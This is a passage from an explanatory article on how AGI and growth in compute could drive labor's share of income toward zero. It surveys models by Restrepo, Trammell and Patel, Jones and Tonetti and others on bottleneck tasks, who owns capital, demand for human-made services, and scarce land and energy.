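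Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Output cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food or moving goods. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it and without its price rising indefinitely. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, design and possibly academic economics.

Compute eventually takes on every bottleneck task. Suppose machines did everything except deliveries. Because the number of people is fixed, deliveries would stay flat while the rest of the economy grew, and their price would keep rising. At some point it would be profitable to use compute for deliveries too. People could still make deliveries, but their labor would no longer limit growth.

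This changes what a worker is worth. Before AGI, machines and workers multiply each other's output. Afterwards their contributions add up. If all work consists of bottleneck tasks, Restrepo's model ends with this equation:

output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

A is the output that one unit of compute produces. Someone whose work would otherwise take five units of compute frees those units for other uses, so they earn 5A. The wage is positive because compute is scarce, but it stops growing because A and the amount of compute needed to replace the worker have both stopped changing. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, because firms would use compute instead if it paid more.

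Comparative advantage does not stop the labor share from falling. People still do best to specialize in the tasks that would take the most compute, but there are too few people to do as much of this work as a growing economy needs. Compute has to do the same work alongside them, and the cost of that compute sets the price of the work.

The labor share can then be no larger than the workers' part of all computing capacity, human and machine:

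labor share ≤ compute needed to replace all workers / (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

As compute grows, this limit goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. Eight billion brains would total between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27, so people still provide almost all of the combined computing power. Compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold before the limit fell to 50%. His figures imply that it has grown roughly a thousandfold since 2007. If that pace continued, the limit would reach 50% in about 30 to 40 years and 1% about 12 years later.

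These dates are very rough. Software may need much less computing than a brain does, or more, and investment has sped up. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) cites an estimate that US spending on AI compute grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. Restrepo's result describes where the economy ends up, but not when it gets there.

### A falling share with stable or rising pay

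Wages can hold steady or even rise while the labor share falls toward zero. Suppose human work yields 60 units of output and machines yield 40. If machine output grows to 5,940 while human work still yields 60, the labor share falls from 60% to 1% and nobody's pay changes. If pay also doubled, the share would still be only about 2%.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot earn less after AGI than before it. A representative group of them could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If their combined wages outside the zone were less than the value of that output, moving them into it would raise total output, which cannot happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. Individual workers can still lose. The premium for a scarce skill disappears at once if better algorithms make a worker's last remaining task automatable, but wages adjust gradually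 if a shortage of compute holds automation back.

The argument about the zone assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. If people also need land or minerals to produce anything, they have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply to their model. Its scarcity eventually stops capital from growing, so automation outpaces capital growth and wages fall to the return on capital, even if some tasks always remain for people. In their simulation, wages peak after about ten years. The labor share does not quite reach zero in this version, because capital stops growing too.

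How fast capital can expand also matters in the near term. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models the US economy up to 2030 without attaching probabilities to its scenarios. In the most extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, and the labor share falls from 60% to 45%. If the trend since 1996 continued, the share would fall by less than one percentage point in four years. In this scenario, output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, so total labor income is almost unchanged and nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital.

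The average wage in this scenario is 9.7% higher than without AI, but wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower and unemployment reaches 11.9%. The average also depends on an uncertain assumption that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the return on capital. The average wage would be 9.2% lower than without AI if the capital stock grew by only 1%, and 30% higher if firms could get any amount of capital at an unchanged return. The labor share stays between 41% and 49% in all these cases, so its fall is a poor predictor of what happens to pay.

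Autor and Kausik go further and argue that a falling labor share has helped to raise wages. The wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labor share, so automation raises wages whenever output per hour grows by a larger percentage than the share falls. They attribute about 16% of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. The reasoning is sound, but the estimate depends on the unit in which they measure capital. Its main term is the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars. If they used thousands of dollars instead, capital per hour would be less than one, its logarithm would be negative, and the same formula would imply that the falling share had lowered wages. They also exclude declines in the share that come from market power, which they expect to reduce wages directly.

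Total labor income can also fall while pay per job rises. If 90 of 100 equally paid jobs disappear and pay doubles in the other ten, total labor income falls by 80%. Edhan and Hellman (2026) find in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that something similar can happen near full automation, when AI makes the remaining workers more productive.

Edhan and Hellman mainly ask whether automation can fund itself. Investment needs saving, and some saving comes out of wages, so very rapid automation could undermine its own funding. They define breakaway as the point at which the owners of machines and AI save enough from their own income to fund all further automation. After that, lower wages no longer slow automation. An additional step of automation can make breakaway easier to sustain even if it reduces output, provided it shifts enough income to those owners.

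### Who owns the capital

The effect of a low labor share on inequality depends on who receives the rest of the income. Suppose the economy in which machine output grows from 40 to 5,940 units has 100 people who each earn 0.6 units from work. If they all own equal parts of the machines, everyone's income rises from 1 unit to 60. If ten people own all the machines instead, wages are the same, but each owner's income rises from about 8 times a non-owner's to about 990 times.

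Actual ownership is closer to the second case. Trammell and Patel compare Gini coefficients, which run from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. But poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded stock held by American households, and the bottom half own 1%. Trammell and Patel think the income coefficient could reach around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

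Trammell and Patel also expect the wealth gap to keep widening. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when more capital raised wages and lowered returns, but would be right once machines can replace workers. They argue that without heavy redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition and saved the most, or to their heirs. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, combining imported technology with underused labor.

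None of this follows from the labor share alone, because governments can change who owns capital or who receives its income. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which puts its oil revenue into a public investment fund. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. Trammell and Patel favor a steeply progressive tax on capital, but think it would need international agreement because owners can move new investment to lower-tax countries. At a 5% annual return, an investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and reinvests all the returns in one of them needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. At 100% a year, which they consider conceivable after full automation, it takes less than a year.

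## Why the labor share might stay above zero

The labor share would approach zero only if machines could do every task that limits output and if capital kept growing. Some critics expect people to keep doing certain tasks, either because machines cannot do them or because customers want a person to do them. Others expect something to stop capital from growing.

### Bottleneck tasks

Suppose a hospital needs tests and nursing. Machines do all the tests, people do all the nursing, and at first half of the hospital's income goes to each task. The number of nurses then stays fixed while machines do more and more tests. How labor's share of the income changes depends on s, the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks.

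| Tests, compared with the start | Output if s = 0.5 | Labor share if s = 0.5 | Labor share if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 24% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 99% | 9% |

When s is 0.5, extra tests are a poor substitute for nursing. Tests become so cheap that the hospital spends almost nothing on them, even though it uses a hundred times as many. Nurses' pay almost quadruples, but output can't more than double.

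*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies this logic to an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The fraction of tasks that people do tends to zero, yet in the paper's simulation labor still earns about two thirds of income, because everything else depends on those few tasks. If automation is too fast relative to investment, the labor share goes to zero instead, as in Korinek and Suh's race between automation and capital.

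Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, also let machines improve at tasks they already do and take over research. With s at 0.3, the long-run labor share depends on the last few tasks:

- If 3% of tasks always stay human, labor eventually gets all the income.
- If machines eventually do every task, labor gets none.
- If human tasks dwindle but never quite run out, labor keeps about 64%.

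When Jones and Tonetti fit the model to historical data on American business, income per person follows almost the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years. Growth over the coming decades might therefore be little help in predicting where the labor share will end up. But if machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, income explodes before 2060 unless people still do some essential tasks.

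Their formula also shows who gains from partial automation. Suppose AI did all of today's cognitive work, worth a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, and nothing else changed. GDP would rise by only 18%. Cognitive output would be free, so AI's owners would earn nothing from it and the income would go to the remaining tasks. If labor had earned two thirds of GDP, half of it from cognitive work, its share would fall to 50%. It could fall further if displaced workers crowded into the remaining jobs.

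Computers offer some evidence for the bottleneck view. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. But these computers needed people to use them, and the figures predate most of the recent spending on AI. If compute takes a growing share of income while its price keeps falling, that would count against the view.

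AGI as defined here leaves no task that only people can do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. That decision is cognitive work too, so AGI could make it. Aghion and colleagues accept that with full automation, output depends on capital alone. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong reason to expect a high labor share before AGI, and a reason to doubt that AGI will come soon, but they don't refute the argument that AGI would push the labor share toward zero.

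A remaining human task also doesn't guarantee labor a large share. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo, that output can grow without limit once machines do enough tasks, even if they don't do all of them. In the last column of the hospital table, nobody automates nursing, but the labor share still falls to 9% because tests can substitute for nursing.

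### Physical work

Physical work is the most concrete candidate for a lasting bottleneck. Moravec's paradox is that many things people find hard, such as mathematics, take relatively little computing, while walking or handling objects takes a great deal. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this difference in computing needs to Restrepo's model.

In Bara's numerical example, cognitive and physical work each earn half of all income. Replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 operations if the work is cognitive and 10^21 if it is physical, and compute grows by about 22% a year. After about 12 years, machines do all the cognitive work and people do only physical work, so the labor share is 50%. After about 92 years, there is enough compute to start automating physical work too, and the share starts falling toward zero. Bara's table lists the share as zero by year 100,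 but his equations imply about 17% then and 1% around year 115.

The labor share would stay at 50% if no amount of compute could replace people in some essential physical task. That is hard to defend, since human bodies do this work with limited energy and computing power. It is more plausible that replacing people would take a very large amount of compute, but that would only delay the fall. The share would also stay above zero if compute stopped growing.

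The 92-year figure is not a reliable forecast. Bara estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations per second but enters it in the model as 10^22 per year, which understates it by a factor of about 30 million. He also assumes a workforce of only about 500,000 people. With the corrected capacity and 3.5 billion workers, the estimate falls to about 50 years. If compute grew at the pace implied by Restrepo's figures, it would fall to about 26. None of these estimates includes the cost of building the robots.

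Compute may not keep growing at its past pace. Thompson and colleagues note that ordinary processors' annual performance gains fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–18. Graphics chips, which run most AI, kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can compensate. Between 2014 and 2023, they did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in computing. Thompson and colleagues also cite an analysis of computer vision, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades in work that AI could already do, even if the AI's cost halved every year. A robot that can do a job may also be too expensive to use, so for physical work the important comparison is between the full cost of an hour of robot labor and the wage.

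### Demand for human-made services

Some services may continue to need human workers because customers want a person to perform them. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace athletes, since much of the value of sport comes from human struggle and achievement. If people always reserve part of their spending for such services, the labor share will stay above zero.

The floor on the labor share can be much lower than the share of consumer spending that goes to human services. Suppose an economy has an income of 1,000, invests 500 of it in machines that other machines build, and consumes the rest. Consumers spend 10% of their 500, or 50, on human services. The workers who provide these services receive 80% of that, or 40, and the remainder pays for venues and equipment. Labor then earns 40 out of 1,000, or 4% of income.

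But the part of spending that goes to people could also rise. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell describes a consumer whose well-being is:

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Consider a consumer with only a mild preference for human services, who can get up to 10 units of well-being from machine-made goods but at most 1 from human services. If the quantity of human services stays at 1, their share of spending is about 9% when the quantity of machine-made goods is 1, 52% when it is 5 and 99% when it is 10. The share rises because the consumer eventually has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing. Trammell thinks standard models miss this possibility because they treat consumer goods and machines as one kind of output, even though people could be essential to a concert without being needed to build robots.

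Trammell nevertheless expects the labor share to approach zero, because people may never tire of everything that machines provide. In legal disputes and wars, success depends on having more than the other side. A philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible would never have enough capital. Inventors also keep adding new products. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything else on songs, but later inventions such as cars and smartphones gave people more goods to buy.

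Human services also take up the customer's time. Some people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and would even if the driver added nothing to the fare. If machine-made experiences become good enough, people might prefer to spend an hour on those instead of with a human performer, whatever the ticket price.

Trammell compares human services to Coca-Cola Original, whose share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% as companies introduced other drinks. The comparison is imperfect because "made by a person" describes a whole category of products, and people can also invent new sports and kinds of performance. Trammell concedes that machine-made entertainment may never replace Lionel Messi or the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But if a few stars earned most of the labor income, a positive labor share would do little for ordinary workers.

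Today's spending is only weak evidence that people will keep paying for human work. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP, and pay in the sector makes up less than 0.6%. Richer people do spend more on health care and education, as Thompson and colleagues note, but these services have needed people because machines could not provide them. A better test is whether people choose a person when a machine offers an equally good service at a lower price, and whether those who do keep choosing a person as they get richer and the machine improves.

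### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Compute would be scarce, so firms would reserve it for the work where AI had the greatest advantage.

A commenter on *What about the horses*, an online essay about AI and jobs, imagines AI that is twice as good as the best economists and 1,000 times as good as the best programmers. An hour of work by a top economist then saves half an hour of AI time, in which the AI can do 500 hours of a top programmer's work. A firm therefore gains from hiring the economist at any hourly wage below the value of that AI time, and competition between firms pushes the wage up to about that level.

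The economist stays employed, but the labor share can still fall, as in Restrepo's model. If labor earns a third of income with one AI per worker, it would earn 0.05% with 1,000 AIs per worker, assuming wages and the value of an hour of AI time stay the same.

Wages depend on how scarce AI is. The commenter also supposes that the AI runs on 10 watts and a human body on about 100. If chips are scarce, an hour of AI time may be worth far more than the electricity it uses, and the economist can live well. If AI is so plentiful that it costs only its electricity, an hour of the economist's work is worth 5 watt-hours of electricity, a twentieth of the energy the economist's body uses in that time.

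The essay replies that more AI makes people more productive by letting them specialize. They may produce more, but the price of what they make can fall faster than their output rises. Edhan and Hellman find that adding AI workers raises total labor income when the AI workers are poor substitutes for people and lowers it when they are close substitutes.

### Whether σ matters and capital can keep growing

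In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, Brian Albrecht notes that most estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, are below one. Trammell and Patel accept this for the past, and Albrecht finds it plausible that AGI will raise σ, so their disagreement is not mainly about today's value. A low σ also would not rule out a falling labor share, since automation can lower the share even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

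Albrecht objects mainly that a falling labor share can settle well above zero. He argues that it reaches zero only if capital grows without limit or if capital and labor are perfect substitutes, which he says would make labor worthless. That overstates the effect of perfect substitution, because in Korinek and Suh's model workers whom machines can fully replace still earn what a unit of capital earns. The labor share therefore falls to zero only if capital keeps growing without limit.

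For capital to keep growing, its return must cover depreciation and the reward savers require, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year. Rapid progress makes this harder because AI hardware becomes obsolete sooner. If chips lose 30% of their value each year and savers require 3%, the return has to stay above 33%. If it dropped below that, investment would only replace old machines, and the capital share might stop rising at 70% or 80%.

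Returns could be high enough to keep capital growing, at least for a time, if they approached the 100% a year that Trammell and Patel consider conceivable. Obsolescence is also a weaker obstacle to that growth than it seems. Old chips lose value when new ones do more for the same money, so the same spending buys more computing each year, and effective capital can grow even if its total market value does not. Neither point shows, however, that returns would stay high forever. If capital stopped growing late enough, the labor share could settle at 1% instead of the 20% or 30% that Albrecht suggests.

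Investors would stop building machines long before their return reached zero. This also limits a thought experiment by the economist Garett Jones in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026). He suggests that AGI could make capital as abundant as air, so that nobody would pay for it and the capital share would go to zero. The post presents the idea as a reductio rather than a forecast.

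### Land and energy

The most likely limit on capital is a resource that machines cannot make more of. Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's result requires AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as workers. If AI cannot replace those resources, growth slows, but the income may go to their owners rather than to workers.

The hospital example shows this if land replaces nursing and s stays at 0.5. At first people do all the work, and they and the landowners each get half of the income. Then machines that can do the same work increase the total amount of work done a hundredfold. The landowners' share rises to 99%. People now do 1% of the work, so they get 1% of the remaining income, or 0.01% of the total. Their wages fall by more than 99.9%. Because land is scarce, the owners of machines get only about 1% of income, and workers are far worse off than if land had been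 plentiful.

History gives some reason to doubt that resources will become this scarce. Mining makes up only 1.2% of US GDP, and Trammell notes that farmers have learned to grow food on less and less land. But an economy that grew much faster than today's would put much more strain on such substitutes for scarce resources. If rents and energy prices rose while machine prices fell, that would be a sign that resources had become the bottleneck.

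Who receives the income also matters for taxes. Albrecht objects to Trammell and Patel's proposed tax on capital because savers would respond by building fewer machines, which would reduce wages as long as people still work alongside machines. International agreement would not solve this problem. He cites Basil Halperin's point that governments could still tax consumption or a fixed resource such as land. A land tax avoids Albrecht's objection because landowners cannot produce less land or move it abroad.
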